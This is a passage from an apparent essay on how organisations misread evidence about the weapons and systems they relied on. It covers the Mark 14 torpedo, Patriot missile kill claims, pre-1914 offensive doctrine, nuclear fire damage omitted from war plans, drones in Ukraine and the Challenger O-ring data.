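Captains reported trouble almost at once. In 45 attacks during the first weeks of fighting around the Philippines, submarines fired at least 96 Mark 14s and sank three ships. The Bureau blamed the crews. It believed the torpedo had passed its tests, and a miss caused by deep running looks much like one caused by bad aim. In January 1942 the Bureau sent a team to Pearl Harbor, which concluded that the problem was poor maintenance and training, made worse by captains who were not aggressive enough. Matthews quotes a staff officer who was there and remembered that the team's leader had found no fault with the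 crew's procedures but had himself set a torpedo's gyroscope backwards. The navy removed some captains from command for supposed incompetence or timidity.

Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded submarines based in Western Australia, decided to investigate the complaints. On 20 June 1942 his men hung a fishing net in a bay near Albany and fired torpedoes into it from 850 yards. The holes showed the torpedoes had run at least 11 feet too deep, according to an account published by the Naval Submarine League. The Bureau objected that he had not balanced the torpedoes correctly. Lockwood repeated the test with the same result, and on 1 August the Bureau confirmed it in its own trials. By the time of the first net test, submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes in combat, about a year's production.

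Dealing with the magnetic exploder took almost another year. It failed partly because the earth's magnetic field varies from place to place, and the designers had tested too little to allow for this. By April 1943 the Bureau accepted that the exploder tended to go off early at shallow settings, but it kept proposing adjustments. Lockwood, now in charge of submarines at Pearl Harbor, gathered evidence from captains' reports and from decoded Japanese radio messages that described torpedoes exploding too soon. In June Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, ordered his submarines to disconnect the device. Submarines in the south-west Pacific kept using it until March 1944, because their commander, Ralph Christie, had helped to develop it and refused to give it up.

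Some captains had already secretly disconnected the exploder. Cox reports that they then exaggerated the size of their targets to justify firing more torpedoes at each. Headquarters therefore received false information about both how crews were using the weapon and what they were sinking. Any ship sunk this way could also have counted as evidence that the exploder worked, even though the crew had disconnected it.

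After the magnetic exploder was disconnected, captains began to hear torpedoes strike ships without exploding. In July 1943 the submarine *Tinosa* hit a stationary tanker with at least eight duds, and its captain kept his last torpedo for inspection. Lockwood had torpedoes fired at underwater cliffs in Hawaii until one failed, and a diver helped recover it. His staff then dropped ten dummy warheads from 90 feet onto a steel plate, and seven of the exploders failed. A square hit slowed the torpedo so violently that the firing pin jammed against its guide rails. A torpedo was more likely to explode after a glancing blow, so the captains with the best aim got some of the worst results. Workshops at Pearl Harbor made a stronger mechanism, and the first submarine to carry a full load of repaired torpedoes left on 30 September 1943. Matthews puts the whole delay at 21 months.

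*A New Perspective*, in *The Submarine Review*, defends the Bureau. Its author, whose father worked on torpedo exploders during the war, used files declassified in 1996. They include a manual of October 1944 describing later versions of the Mark 14's exploder, with an electrical switch in place of the mechanical firing pin. The article concludes that it is unfair to call the Bureau unresponsive or bumbling, and it makes a good case that the Bureau's engineers went on to design better exploders. But it does little to excuse the Bureau's response in 1942. The manual dates from a year after Lockwood's repair, and it can't show how often crews used the new versions in combat. The article also accepts that the first two years of the war were the torpedo's real test, that the torpedo failed badly, and that captains wrongly took the blame.

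The navy also became too pessimistic about its aircraft torpedo, the Mark 13. It had told pilots to fly low and slowly when dropping the torpedo, to protect its fragile parts, but this made the planes easy to shoot down. At the battle of Midway in June 1942, nearly all the torpedo bombers were lost without scoring a hit. Later tests showed that the angle at which the torpedo entered the water mattered more than speed or height, and that low, slow drops damaged it more. After Midway the navy put fewer torpedo bombers on its carriers. Cox argues that this saved some Japanese ships, because a much-improved Mark 13 was in service by 1944.

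### The Patriot missile

Iraq fired about 80 modified Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia during the 1991 Gulf War, and Patriot batteries launched missiles at about 44 of them. Television showed explosions in the night sky, and American officials described an almost perfect record. But a Patriot can explode without hitting anything, because its fuse is meant to detonate close to the target and spray it with metal pellets, and the missile destroys itself if it finds no target.

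The crews' screens were misleading too. The House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War* (1992) explains that the computer displayed a "probable kill" if a Patriot detonated near the target's calculated position. The fuse could go off at up to six times the distance at which the pellets were likely to destroy a warhead. The Scuds also tended to break up as they fell, and at least 45 per cent of the 158 Patriots launched went after debris or false targets.

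Better records would have helped, but Patriot units didn't routinely use data recorders, apparently because the army feared the recorders might cause a malfunction. Operators could print some radar data by pressing a button, but few people would remember to do that during an attack. Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues (1999) note in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* that many other air-defence radars had built-in recorders.

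The army's definition of success also affected the result. *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness* (Hildreth, 1992) lists the army's three categories. A "warhead kill" meant that the Patriot had destroyed the warhead or turned it into a dud. A "mission kill" meant that it had diverted the Scud, with no significant damage in the defended area. "No kill" meant that the warhead had exploded on the ground and caused significant damage. Hildreth, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, objected that these categories left no room for uncertainty. If investigators found no damage, the army usually took that as proof of success, even where the warhead might have landed unseen in the desert.

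| Date of official claim | Scuds stopped, as a share of those engaged |
|---|---|
| During the war | 100% |
| March 1991 | 96% |
| May 1991 | 69% |
| April 1992 | 59% |
| April 1992, warheads destroyed with "high confidence" only | 25% |

The House committee puts the army's overall claim in April 1992 at 52 per cent. It probably left out the mission kills, because Sullivan and colleagues count 22 destroyed warheads and four mission kills among the 44 engagements, which gives 50 per cent without the mission kills and 59 per cent with them.

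The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, examined the evidence for the army's earlier claim of about 70 per cent. Davis (1992) testified in *Operation Desert Storm* that one of the two main sources was a spreadsheet compiled from telephone calls. In several entries, operators had reported destroying more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched. The officer responsible for the spreadsheet said he had never intended it as an analysis of performance.

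The other source was a draft survey of damage that covered only a third of the Saudi engagements. One engineer had done the fieldwork in 24 days, reaching sites days or weeks after the attacks, by which time people had often filled in the craters. A photograph supposedly showing a disabled warhead actually showed a fuel tank.

The army revised its analysis, and the GAO checked it again. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in about 9 per cent of engagements, such as a recovered Scud with holes made by Patriot fragments. The evidence was weaker for another 16 per cent. The GAO concluded that nobody had collected enough data to determine the true success rate, so these figures are not estimates of it.

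### What the television pictures could show

Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, first compared damage in Israel before and after Patriots arrived. The damage was greater afterwards. The difference was not statistically significant, but Postol argued that it was inconsistent with a 96 per cent success rate. Three other physicists later studied the damage in more detail, and according to Sullivan and colleagues, the three physicists' results supported Postol's.

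Postol and his colleague George Lewis also collected news footage of the engagements and set out their method in *Video evidence on the effectiveness of patriot during the 1991 gulf war (1993)*. A news camera recorded 30 frames a second, and a Scud could travel about 70 metres between frames. The footage was too coarse to confirm a hit, because the Patriot's pellets were effective only within 5 to 10 metres, but it could reveal a large miss.

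Lewis and Postol looked for the first frame that showed the Patriot's fireball and measured the gap between the fireball and the Scud. If *J* is the distance the Scud appears to move between frames, and the gap is *N* times as long, then for gaps longer than one frame's movement:

true miss distance ≥ *J* × (*N* − 1)

They subtracted one because the Patriot might have exploded just after the previous frame, giving the Scud almost a full frame to move on. They counted a clear miss only if *N* was at least 3. For a Scud seen from the side, that means a miss of at least 140 metres at an altitude of 10 to 12 kilometres, or at least 66 metres at 3 kilometres, where the Scud had slowed down.

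Of the 32 attempted Patriot interceptions that the analysts could measure, 24 were clear misses. In the other eight, the fireball covered the Scud, so they looked at what happened next. In one case that Postol (1992) described to Congress, the Patriot had apparently struck a piece of fuel tank while the warhead flew on and exploded on the ground. When the analysts included footage that showed only part of an engagement, they scored 29 engagements and found 28 failures, one uncertain case and no destroyed warheads.

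These results contradict the army's figures even without a comparison of individual Scuds. A success rate of 59 per cent in 44 engagements implies 18 failures. Postol and Lewis still counted 26 failures after removing possible duplicates and the uncertain case, and the count would still be 26 if every Patriot that the cameras missed had succeeded.

### The replies

Peter Zimmerman, a physicist at a Washington research institute, argued that slow cameras would make a successful interception look late by showing the fireball behind the Scud. He also suggested that some flashes on the ground came from burning fuel or the force of impact. *Postol's Video Analysis* (GAO, 1992) reported that experts in universities, industry and government thought the footage too poor to count hits or misses. The GAO had not done its own technical review of the videos.

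Charles Zraket, a former head of the research organisation MITRE, argued that if so many warheads had exploded, they would have caused much more devastation in populated areas. But the House committee noted that many of these Scuds had come down in the desert, the sea or thinly populated places. Some Scuds that no Patriot had engaged also broke up or failed to explode, which the army would have counted as evidence of success if a Patriot had been fired at them.

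The American Physical Society appointed a panel of physicists to examine the dispute. In their report, Sullivan and colleagues agreed that slow, two-dimensional footage cannot give an exact miss distance, but found that Postol and Lewis had allowed for this. They also judged that the leading object in the videos fell at about the speed expected of a warhead, much faster than an empty fuel tank would. Zimmerman had by then withdrawn an argument based on the size of the fireballs.

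The panel did not analyse the videotapes itself, so it could not vouch for the individual measurements. It also could not compare the two sides' assessments of each Scud, because the army's scores were secret. *Stein, Kantelis and Zimmerman (1999), in Response to Science & Global Security Article*, continued the argument in the same journal. Robert Stein worked for Raytheon, which made the Patriot.

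The army said in its defence that it knew the Patriot had been an operational success but had no scientific proof, because it had been fighting a war and not running a test range. That is a reasonable explanation for the missing data, but it does not explain how officials arrived at the figure of 96 per cent.

### Who held the missing evidence

| Weapon | Where the evidence was | Who brought it to light |
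|---|---|---|
| British night bombers | In the RAF's own photographs | A civil servant working for Churchill's adviser |
| Mark 14 torpedo | Nowhere, until somebody ran a simple test | A submarine commander acting without the Bureau's approval |
| Patriot missile | Partly unrecorded, and otherwise divided among the US Army, Israel and television companies | Congressional auditors and outside physicists |

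The RAF could have corrected its belief most easily, because it already had the photographs and only had to compare them with the crews' reports. The Bureau of Ordnance had no such evidence, but it had torpedoes, engineers and a testing station, and a fishing net was enough to reveal the first fault. When the Bureau rejected Lockwood's result, either of them could repeat the test, whereas the army had no way to repeat the Gulf War.

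Some of the missing Patriot data was in Israel. The Israelis surveyed impact sites quickly, and late in the war they attached recorders to a few Patriot units. Moshe Arens, then Israel's defence minister, later said that the Patriot had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel, whereas the US Army's revised claim was a 40 per cent success rate there.

Israeli data had also exposed a more urgent fault. *GAO's Patriot Missile Defense (1992)* found that a software error made the Patriot's tracking less accurate the longer the system ran. Israel gave US Army officials data showing some loss of accuracy. Two weeks later, a battery at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, that had been running for more than 100 hours failed to track a Scud, which then destroyed an American barracks.

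The army had left the main assessment to the Patriot's programme office, with paid help from Raytheon. Sullivan and colleagues recommended that a weapon's managers and manufacturer not be the only people to study its performance. When they published their review in 1999, the Defense Department's official figure was still 59 per cent.

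## Histories of military doctrine

European officers watched machine guns and trenches in use during the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 and reported on them at length. Yet in August 1914 French infantry marched against the Germans in red trousers with fixed bayonets, and armies on both sides suffered very heavy losses. Historians still disagree about whether the generals misread the evidence or understood it and took the risk. There are similar disputes about American plans for nuclear war, in which officials left out fire damage for decades, and about the drones that both sides have used in Ukraine.

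### What observers reported from Manchuria

Japan and Russia fought mainly in Manchuria, in north-eastern China, with barbed wire, searchlights, rapid-firing artillery and machine guns. About forty foreign officers observed the Japanese side. Britain tried harder to learn from this war than from any other foreign campaign, according to Philip Towle's paper in Lone and Towle's *Aspects of the Russo-Japanese War* (1998), and produced three official histories of it. Tachikawa's (立川) *フランスから見た日露戦争*, a Japanese study of the French view of the war, lists among its sources 16 sets of lessons that the French general staff compiled between December 1905 and March 1907.

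Observers of the Russo-Japanese War noticed the machine gun's effects. A. L. Haldane, a British officer with the Japanese, wrote that attackers had suffered severely wherever the Russians had placed machine guns. His colleague C. A. L. Yate described an assault at Port Arthur, the Russian naval base, in which machine guns firing from the flank were the main obstacle and the few men who got through the wire all died. Sir Ian Hamilton, the best-known British observer, recorded that five Russian attacks on a Japanese trench with a single machine gun all failed.

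Several British officers who observed the Russo-Japanese War, from both sides of the front, reported that the two armies had begun to spread their infantry out. The British army had done the same during the Boer War a few years earlier. But conservative officers at home denied that infantry needed open formations to survive machine-gun fire, and credited Japan's victory to courage and wide turning movements. Lone and Towle describe the conservatives' view gradually winning as the war receded. In 1911, after Douglas Haig had concluded that a war of masses needed mass tactics, the army packed its infantry more closely together.

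Observers could also explain away what they saw. Russian and Japanese cavalry mostly dismounted and fought with carbines, because charging was suicidal. Most observers blamed poor horsemen or unsuitable ground, much as the US Navy later blamed submarine captains for the Mark 14 torpedo's failures. Hamilton reported that determined infantry could still take entrenched positions. He had not been at Port Arthur, where he would have seen Japanese infantry hanging on the barbed wire, according to RealClearHistory's *Bias, Rejection of Military History Stunts Growth* (2022). But his absence can't fully explain his conclusion, since he had recorded what one machine gun could do.

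Some British officers drew the opposite lesson. A year after the war Sir John French, who would lead the British army to France in 1914, expected future wars to be stationary and dominated by firepower, with movement possible only in the dark. Launcelot Kiggell, a staff officer, thought the fighting in Manchuria had proved such ideas wrong. Roads to the Great War's *Now all roads lead to France and heavy is the tread* (2020) quotes him as saying that victory was now won "by the bayonet, or by the fear of it".

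Kiggell's view had some support, because the side that attacked had won the war. The historian Robert Citino, writing for HistoryNet, gives the losses from some of the main attacks.

| Attack | Japanese method | Japanese losses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanshan, May 1904 | Nine charges up a fortified hill, helped by gunboats | Nearly 5,000 | Russians withdrew |
| Port Arthur, August 1904 | Six days of frontal assaults after a short bombardment | Over 18,000 | Attack failed |
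| 203 Metre Hill, Port Arthur, from November 1904 | Infantry assaults with 11-inch howitzers | About 8,000 | Japanese took the hill, and the port surrendered in January |
| Mukden, February–March 1905 | Frontal assaults and a wide turning movement | About 75,000 | Russians withdrew |

### The cult of the offensive

*The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War* (Van Evera, 1984) argues that Europeans largely overlooked the defensive lessons of four recent wars, including the one in Manchuria. Rifled and repeating guns, machine guns, barbed wire and railways had all strengthened the defender. Yet every European power adopted an offensive doctrine between 1892 and 1913. Joseph Joffre, the French chief of staff, declared that his army knew no law but the offensive. British and French officers believed that attacking raised morale, and that high morale could overcome firepower.

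Ferdinand Foch, who taught at the French staff college and later commanded the Allied armies, offered a mathematical proof that better firearms help the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and every man fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If every man instead fires ten times a minute with a better rifle, the difference grows to 10,000.

Foch's arithmetic is correct, but he should have counted hits instead of bullets. Men in a trench can aim steadily at attackers who are upright and in the open. If one in 100 of the defenders' shots hits somebody, and only one in 1,000 of the attackers' shots does, then with the slow rifles the attackers will initially lose 10 men a minute and the defenders 2. With the fast rifles, they will lose 100 and 20. Faster fire multiplies the advantage of whichever side already has one, which in this example is the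 defenders.

Van Evera thinks this error helped to cause the war. If attacking is easy, a state gains more by conquest, has more to fear from its neighbours, and benefits more from moving first. Governments that believed in the offensive therefore had reason to mobilise quickly in July 1914 and little time to negotiate.

Jack Snyder, in *Ideology of the Offensive*, gives more weight to armies' own interests. French officers worried that politicians would replace the professional army with one made up mostly of reservists. Reservists might be good enough to hold a trench, but officers thought an attack required long-serving regulars. A doctrine of attack therefore protected the army as an institution, whatever its merits against Germany.

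Changes in French regulations give Snyder's account some support. After losing to Prussia in 1870–71, the French army concluded that troops in close order could no longer manoeuvre or fight under fire, and in 1875 it ordered them to spread out. By 1884 it was moving back towards massed attack. It returned to dispersion and concealment in 1904, impressed by the Boers' defence against the British, but by 1913 it again favoured the attack. Weapons became more lethal throughout this period, so weapons alone can't explain why French officers twice moved away from dispersion. But France's strategic position also changed. Its alliance with Russia depended on both countries attacking Germany early, so that Germany could not defeat them one at a time.

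### The case for the generals

*Men against Fire* (Howard, 1984) argues that the armies had seen the problem of firepower and were trying to solve it. According to the summary in Koenigsberg's *Review Essay of Military Strategy and the Origins of the First World War*, the generals took the Japanese as their model. The Japanese charged with bayonets only at the end of a long and careful advance. They suffered very heavy losses, but the charges worked, and European theorists inferred that they would work again. The armies also emphasised morale because many of their soldiers in a European war would be reservists, and officers doubted that men used to the comforts of modern life would keep advancing under fire.

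Citino thinks the generals' conclusion was natural. A staff officer studying the Russo-Japanese War in 1910 would have seen that the Japanese kept attacking, tolerated the losses and won. *The 'Cult of the Offensive' Revisited* (2002) goes further and finds a compelling military rationale for the offensive spirit. By this account, its advocates wanted soldiers strong enough to make use of the new weapons, and did not expect courage to defeat machines.

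These historians have largely disproved the claim that the generals ignored firepower, but it is less clear that the generals reasoned well about it. Japanese infantry had help from gunboats at Nanshan and from heavy howitzers at 203 Metre Hill, and at Mukden a turning movement threatened the Russians' line of retreat. Russian commanders also tended to withdraw when they might have counter-attacked. The August assault on Port Arthur came closest to testing determination alone, and it failed. Anyone comparing the four attacks could have concluded that artillery and manoeuvre made the difference. Bailey, a historian and retired British general, finds that the emphasis on morale led armies to neglect the most obvious lessons about how to organise and apply physical force.

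Events after 1914 support each side in part. 1914-1918-online's *Warfare 1914-1918* notes that every army had developed tactics for combining artillery with infantry, and that machine guns were still relatively scarce when the war began. By the later battles of 1915, well-supplied attackers could often capture the enemy's front line, but they didn't get much further because they advanced slower than walking pace while the defenders brought up reserves by train. Foch had dismissed the sieges in Manchuria as the result of long supply lines and poor roads, which Western Europe did not have. He was right about the difference but misjudged whom it would help, because good transport let defenders fill a gap before attackers could exploit it.

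By 1918 armies had learned to attack successfully by coordinating artillery, infantry, tanks and aircraft. The pre-war generals were therefore right that attackers could cross a zone of fire, but badly wrong about the methods and casualties involved.

Some historians also doubt that the generals expected an easy victory. *The New History of World War I and What It Means* argues that German leaders went to war knowing that it would almost certainly be long and bloody. 1914-1918-online's *On the Road to Modern War* (2014) similarly describes the "short-war illusion" as turning into a short-war desire, as even the German general staff began to accept that a war might last. If so, Germany's leaders misjudged modern weapons less badly than Van Evera suggests, and chose to accept the risk. But generals who expected a long war could still have used the wrong infantry formations.

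### Why American planners left out nuclear fire

The atomic bombs dropped in 1945 destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki by both blast and fire. For more than half a century, American war planners calculated the damage from blast and left out the damage from fire. Eden (2003), in *Whole World on Fire*, traces the omission to the US Air Force's doctrine of precision bombing. An air force that means to destroy a particular factory or bridge needs to know how much pressure will wreck it. The air force and its contractors therefore studied and tested structures and became very good at predicting blast damage, but they built up no comparable knowledge of fire.

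Eden calls such settled habits of problem-solving and measurement an organisational frame. She adapted the concept from the sociologist Wiebe Bijker's technological frame, but starts with an organisation's history and goals, which determine the kinds of experts it recruits. Planners who have good figures for blast and none for fire find blast easier to use and ask for more research on it, which widens the gap. After some decades, the lack of figures for fire can look like proof that nobody could produce any.

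A military briefing from the 1980s, recounted in Eden's *Response to My Critics* (2006), shows how a frame works. An officer was presenting the nuclear war plan as percentages of targets destroyed when a listener asked how many people the attack would kill. The officer replied that they were talking about "counter-military operations" and went on to the next point.

The omission matters more for larger bombs. In textbook approximations, the distance at which blast reaches a given pressure grows with the cube root of the bomb's explosive yield, *Y*, while the distance at which its heat reaches a given intensity in clear air grows with the square root:

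blast radius ∝ *Y*^(1/3)  heat radius ∝ *Y*^(1/2)

A bomb 20 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima would produce the same blast pressure about 2.7 times as far away and the same intensity of heat about 4.5 times as far away, though haze reduces the distance for heat. Area grows with the square of distance, so a fire that reached 1.5 times as far as the blast would cover 2.25 times the area.

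Eden concludes that actual destruction could be two to five times what planners predicted, and that the United States therefore built far more warheads, and more destructive ones, than its war plans required.

### Can anyone predict a mass fire?

Nobody disputes that nuclear weapons start fires, but planners left fire out of their damage estimates because they thought its extent depended too much on weather, season, wind and building contents to be predicted. Researchers who agreed with them modelled fire as spreading from one point to the next. In such a model, small differences, such as the width of a street or a shower of rain, can decide whether a whole district burns.

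In the 1980s a group led by the physicist Harold Brode, working under government contracts, modelled the fires from a nuclear explosion on a much larger scale. The explosion starts many fires at almost the same moment. The heated air rises over a whole region and draws in strong winds at ground level, which drive the fires together. If that happens, it hardly matters which building catches fire first. The physicist Theodore Postol argued that the sceptics had erred by modelling the fire on too small a scale.

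Postol and Brode persuaded Eden that, for high-yield weapons exploded in or near cities, fire usually reaches further than blast and is about as predictable, even in most rain, fog and snow. She found their reasoning consistent with the mass fires of the Second World War. Brode's group developed a way to include fire in the existing damage calculations, which the Pentagon nearly adopted but decided against in 1992.

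Peter Zimmerman (2005), reviewing *Whole World on Fire* for *Physics Today*, rejected much of Eden's argument. He and Postol had already been on opposite sides of the Patriot dispute. He accused Eden of mistaking ordinary government inertia for a conspiracy, and noted that the physicist Hans Bethe had published maps comparing the effects of small and very large nuclear weapons as early as 1950. Planners normally choose to explode a bomb in the air, where reflected shock waves extend the blast, but Zimmerman read Eden's opening example as an explosion on the ground, which would make fire look more important. He added that maps of Hiroshima showed blast destroying a far larger area than fire.

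Zimmerman's charge of conspiracy is mistaken, because Eden attributes the neglect of fire to routine. She considered whether officers left out fire because they found it horrifying or feared the public's reaction, and found little evidence of either. Zimmerman's own explanation, inertia, is fairly close to hers. The Hiroshima maps are also weak evidence about larger bombs, since Zimmerman himself describes fire as the main effect of high-yield weapons.

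Zimmerman's best point is that nobody could reliably calculate the effects of mass fires until the 1980s, so planners in 1955 had no reliable figures to use. Eden would reply that the air force helped create this gap by funding research on blast and neglecting fire. Zimmerman's defence also does not cover the 1992 decision, when planners had a method and declined to use it.

Scholars in Eden's own field had different doubts. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson thought she should have remained neutral about the physics and explained how each group came to its belief. He also asked whether Brode's computer code contained adjustable factors that would make it unreliable in untested conditions. Eden admitted that she had not looked into this when she wrote the book. From preliminary enquiries, she thought such factors mattered less in calculating weapons effects than in designing weapons. She said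 she had intended to treat both sides alike but had become convinced that one was right, and she reasoned that people can go on arguing after the science is settled.

The physics is less settled than Eden's book requires. Nobody has measured the fire from a modern high-yield weapon over a city, so both sides depend on models and on fires from the 1940s. Her case is strong evidence that planners neglected a large effect, but weaker evidence for the exact size of their mistake, because their predictions can't be checked against a measurement.

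### Drones after Nagorno-Karabakh

Azerbaijan defeated Armenia in a 44-day war over Nagorno-Karabakh in the autumn of 2020, and released many videos of its drones destroying tanks and air-defence vehicles. The videos were a highly selected sample, because Azerbaijan had no reason to publish its misses, but some commentators announced a revolution in warfare and the end of the tank. The Modern War Institute's *Learning the Wrong Lessons* criticises people for using the war to support theories they already held. It compares them with J. F. C. Fuller, the British officer who argued for all-tank formations until his death in 1966, although experience had shown that tanks fought best alongside infantry and artillery.

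In a 2022 article in *International Security*, Antonio Calcara and colleagues examined the wars in Nagorno-Karabakh, Syria and Libya and argued that drones had not revolutionised war. Drones were vulnerable to air defences and electronic jamming, and they did best against opponents who used those defences badly. The first months of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine seemed to fit this argument. Ukraine's large Turkish drones destroyed many vehicles at first, but became much less useful once the Russians had organised their air defences.

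Both armies then turned to small, cheap drones that an operator steers into the target through a video link. In February 2025 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds, of the Royal United Services Institute in London, estimated that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment, and reported that 60 to 80 per cent of these explosive drones failed to reach their target. The two figures are compatible because Ukraine launched so many drones. Enthusiasts can quote the first figure and sceptics the second, but neither shows what Ukraine would have achieved by spending the same money and effort on artillery shells.

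Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak who served with a Ukrainian drone unit, assessed what its drones added to the other weapons available in a June 2025 article in *War on the Rocks*. He put the unit's success rate at 43 per cent of sorties, or 20 to 30 per cent when abandoned sorties were counted. Most of the successful strikes hit something that another weapon had already hit. Fewer than 10 per cent of missions did something that no other available weapon could have done. His account covers one unit over six months, but few published accounts try to separate what drones added from what they hit.

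The enthusiasts got new evidence from Hedgehog 2025, an exercise held in Estonia that May with more than 16,000 troops from 12 NATO countries. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2026 that about ten Ukrainians playing the enemy had "destroyed" 17 armoured vehicles and made 30 other strikes in half a day. A participant said the NATO troops had moved about without disguise and left their tents and vehicles in the open.

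The exercise is good evidence that those units had not learned to hide from drones, but much weaker evidence of how many vehicles they would have lost in a war. The strikes were simulated, so the count depends on assumptions about how many drones get through and what they do when they arrive. On the front line, most drones failed.

NATO officers who doubt that Ukraine is a model for their own wars often point out that neither side there controls the air. They argue that Western air forces would destroy the enemy's drone crews and supply lines before the front could freeze. They may be right, but Foch gave the same kind of reason for discounting the war in Manchuria, and the difference he identified was also real. Exercises that include air power, jamming and experienced drone crews on both sides could begin to show the more useful thing, which is whether the difference in air power would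 help the attacker or the defender.

### What the archives cannot settle

Historians can often show that officers read evidence selectively, but that doesn't prove the officers were wrong. Captain Pakenham, a British naval observer with the Japanese fleet, reported that its gunfire became more accurate when each gun crew aimed for itself. Admiral Sir John Fisher, who was planning the battleship *Dreadnought*, wanted central control of the guns. He accepted Pakenham's evidence that future battles would be fought at long range but rejected his view on aiming. As Lone and Towle record, critics could fairly accuse Fisher of picking the parts that suited him. Yet he was right about central control, which all effective naval gunnery in the First World War used.

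A bad result doesn't prove that a decision was foolish. Suppose French planners had believed that an early attack in August 1914 offered a 40 per cent chance of winning the war, and that waiting offered 25 per cent. Attacking would have been the better choice, even with a 60 per cent chance of failure. The war happened only once, so historians can't check those odds against a run of similar wars. They are also prone to hindsight bias because they know how the attacks ended.

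Comparing organisations that had the same evidence but different doctrines would help show whether doctrine caused the misjudgements. This is difficult for 1914, because all the European powers favoured the offensive. It is more promising for fire damage from nuclear weapons. The RAF had spent much of the Second World War burning cities, so if doctrine led American planners to omit fire, British planners should have been more likely to include it. The comparison would be imperfect, since American bombers had also burned Tokyo and other Japanese cities in 1945. Eden asked historians about British practice, and some retired generals about Soviet practice, but got no clear answer. She calls such a comparison perhaps the most important extension of her work, and the most difficult.

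Archives can show whether people tried to find out if they were wrong. Someone who knows that a decision is risky has good reason to learn more about the risk. The British General Staff, by contrast, turned down a pre-war request for light machine guns from the army's own musketry school because it considered them tactically unnecessary, not because of money. In exercises, when infantry stopped to exchange fire instead of advancing, senior officers looked for ways to make them advance.

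The War Office never printed the reports of Sir Montagu Gerard, who led the British observers on the Russian side and foresaw the direction of modern warfare better than many of his colleagues. Towle calls this ominous, but the army may have had a simpler reason than dislike of what Gerard wrote, since he died during the campaign and thieves took many of his possessions.

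## Official inquiries into systems kept in service

An official inquiry can demand internal documents and question the people who wrote them, while historians of doctrine have to work with whatever papers survive. Inquiries can therefore often establish who knew about a fault while a system was still in use, as they did for the booster rockets on NASA's space shuttle, the Boeing 737 MAX airliner and the accounting software in British post offices.

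### Damage to the shuttle's O-rings

Two solid-fuel boosters helped launch each space shuttle. Workers at the launch site stacked each booster from steel segments and sealed the joints between them, known as field joints, with pairs of rubber O-rings. On 28 January 1986, hot gas escaped through a field joint in one of *Challenger*'s boosters. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

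The Presidential Commission on the Challenger accident found that doubts about the booster joint went back to 1977, four years before the shuttle first flew. The manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had calculated that pressure inside the booster would squeeze the joint shut, but a test showed that it pulled the metal parts slightly apart. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He drafted two further memos of protest, which his branch chief signed and sent in 1978 and 1979. The commission found no reply to either.

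On the space shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into one of the O-rings that sealed the booster joints. Nobody had expected gas to reach the rings, and this remained the deepest erosion ever found on a field joint. The review before the next flight didn't discuss it. In December 1982 NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center accepted that the second ring in each pair might not seal if the first one failed, and reclassified the joint as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup for such parts. Officials waived the rule in March 1983, a week before the next launch, and many of them continued to describe the second ring as a backup.

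After more erosion in early 1984, Thiokol calculated that hot gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber from a sealing ring. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed, so NASA kept flying with a margin of about 5 per cent. In April 1985, a ring in the joint between a booster and its nozzle lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum. It had never sealed, and only the second ring had held back the gas.

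Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, responded with a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for six flights in a row. In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem, although its engineers were still looking for a solution. When the commission asked Brian Russell, the Thiokol manager who drafted the request, why he had done so, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before *Challenger*'s last launch, Marshall's tracking system wrongly listed the problem as closed.

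### What the undamaged flights showed

On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to launch below 53°F, the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. The rings on *Challenger* would be at about 31°F. After managers and engineers argued by telephone for about three hours, Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice.

Seven space shuttle flights before the Challenger accident had come back with damaged field joints, at temperatures of 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. These figures alone show no obvious pattern, and hot gas had blown past field-joint O-rings on both the coldest and the warmest of these flights. According to the Presidential Commission, the managers considering the Challenger launch looked only at flights with damage. Including the undamaged flights shows that damage was more common at low temperatures.

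| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights with field-joint damage | Flights without |
|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 0 |
| 66–81°F | 3 | 16 |

The commission counts three of 20 flights in the lower row because it includes one whose boosters sank before anybody could inspect them. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of the 23 inspected flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be 35 in 8,855, or about 0.4 per cent. The managers had chosen cases by their outcome and then looked for a cause, a mistake that Geddes describes in studies of economic growth. The University of Waterloo has used the episode to teach students the danger of judging a trend from part of the data.

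Leak checks, as well as temperature, could have caused the damage. Before each flight, workers pumped air into the joints to check for leaks, and the air could blow holes in the putty that shielded the rings. In early 1984 NASA raised the pressure in this check to 200 pounds per square inch for field joints, and all four cold flights came after the change. But among the 15 flights checked at the higher pressure, field joints were damaged on all four cold flights and on only two of the 11 warmer ones, a split that would arise by chance about 1 per cent of the time.

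Pressure probably mattered as well. As NASA raised the pressure for the nozzle joints in two steps, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12 to 56 and then 88 per cent. Nozzle joints were also damaged in warm weather, so an analyst who combined them with the field joints would have found damage on all four cold flights and on ten of the 19 warmer ones. Chance alone would produce a split like that about one time in nine. The link with cold appears strong only to an analyst who already knows to treat field joints separately.

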